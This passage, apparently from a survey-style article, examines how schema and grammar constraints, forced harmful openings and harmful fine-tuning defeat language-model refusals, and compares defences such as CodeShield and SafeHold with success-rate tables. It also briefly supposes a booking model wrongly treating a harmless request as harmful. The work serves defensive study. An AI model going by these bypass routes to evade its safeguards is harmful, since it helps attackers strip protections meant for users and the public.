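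Longer openings weaken this protection. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested models with the same kind of training and found that they refused only about 40% of the time after 500 tokens of forced harmful text. The paper's remedy inserts, at regular intervals, the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which prompts the model to reconsider. This restored the refusal rate to over 95% on most models that already had good safety training. However, the software that runs the model has to insert the marker, so someone running the model locally can leave it out.

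A schema can also place its text later in the reply. Lyu and colleagues therefore picked 32 random points in a refusal, inserted a harmful passage at the point from which the model was most likely to continue the harm, and trained the model to return to the refusal. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on Llama-2-7B for harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

| Training | Inserted in a refusal, 25 tokens | Inserted in a refusal, 100 tokens | At the start of a reply, 100 tokens |
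|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 84.3% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 18.4% | 34.3% | 20.9% |
| Refusals after an inserted passage | 2.7% | 5.9% | 21.2% |

Both improved methods still fail about a fifth of the time after a harmful opening of 100 tokens, perhaps partly because neither trains on passages longer than 50 tokens in this comparison.

These methods teach a model to return to a refusal in ordinary language. They might work against EnumAttack if the schema includes an open text field where the model could write the refusal. They offer much less protection against a code grammar, which has little or no room for prose. None of the three papers tested its training under a token mask.

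When a mask blocks refusals, training that makes harmful text less likely could be more useful than training that only makes refusals more likely. The method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* makes harmful text less likely well beyond the opening tokens. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) used harmful openings in training and also randomly removed the internal pattern most closely associated with refusal, so that the model had to learn to refuse without it.

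*ShallowDefend* trains the model to write an assessment of the user's intent, followed by a token that records its decision. The training affects the whole assessment instead of just the opening words. A strict schema would leave no room for the assessment, but the method could still work where the mask applies only to the model's final reply and not to its thinking, as Anthropic's does.

No method of training models to refuse is clearly best. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three methods on models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The study looked for refusals that didn't depend on a few fragile components, didn't reduce general ability and remained easy to correct with small edits. No method met all three criteria.

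### What retraining can undo

Anyone who retrains an open-weight model can remove the protection that safety training gave it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful examples, and its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six training steps. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning of five newer models reduced the probability that a reply opens with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07.

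That paper's defence, SafeHold, restored much of the lost probability. Qi and colleagues had also found a partial remedy, which limits how far fine-tuning can shift the first five tokens of a reply. With this limit, the attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can impose such limits, but someone retraining a model at home can presumably leave them out.

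Zhang, Lu and Li didn't test whether CodeShield survives fine-tuning. Even if fine-tuning removes it, CodeShield makes an attack harder. A local attacker who could otherwise just switch on a standard feature of the software has to obtain harmful examples and retrain the model, which takes more skill and equipment.

### Harmless output that is wrong

All three CodeShield models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, though the researchers attacked models as large as gpt-oss-120b. Larger models might learn the three ranks more reliably, but they might also lose more coding ability in training or respond differently to grammars that exclude harmless code.

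A programming language's full grammar always permits some harmless program, which a model can learn to write, but a JSON schema may permit no harmless output. If a field has only one permitted value and that value is harmful, every valid reply contains it, however well the model is trained. Where a schema leaves some fields open, the model could fill them with unrelated text, but it would have to learn to do so for thousands of different schemas instead of one grammar.

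Even where this works, software may mistake the harmless reply for a real one. Suppose the restaurant trains its booking model in the style of CodeShield. A customer asks for a table for a murder mystery dinner, and the model wrongly treats the request as harmful. If it can't refuse, it writes an unrelated booking instead:

```json
{ "name": "Ana", "party_size": 4, "seating": "bar" }
```

The output fits the schema, so the restaurant holds a table for a guest who doesn't exist, and the real customer has none. If this happened to 0.1% of a million legitimate requests, it would create 1,000 false records with no error messages. Code has the same problem when a program is accepted only because it runs, although tests of what the program does should catch most mistakes.

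A fixed marker, such as the name "REFUSED", would let the restaurant's software recognise these replies, but an attacker could exclude the marker from the schema, just as a narrower grammar excluded GPT-5's empty program. A hosting company can prevent this by sending refusals through a separate value that the customer's schema can't remove. Since CodeShield ranks refusals above unrelated code, a model trained with it might use that value whenever it was available and otherwise produce unrelated output. The model would first need training to use the value, because CodeShield's refusals are in ordinary prose.
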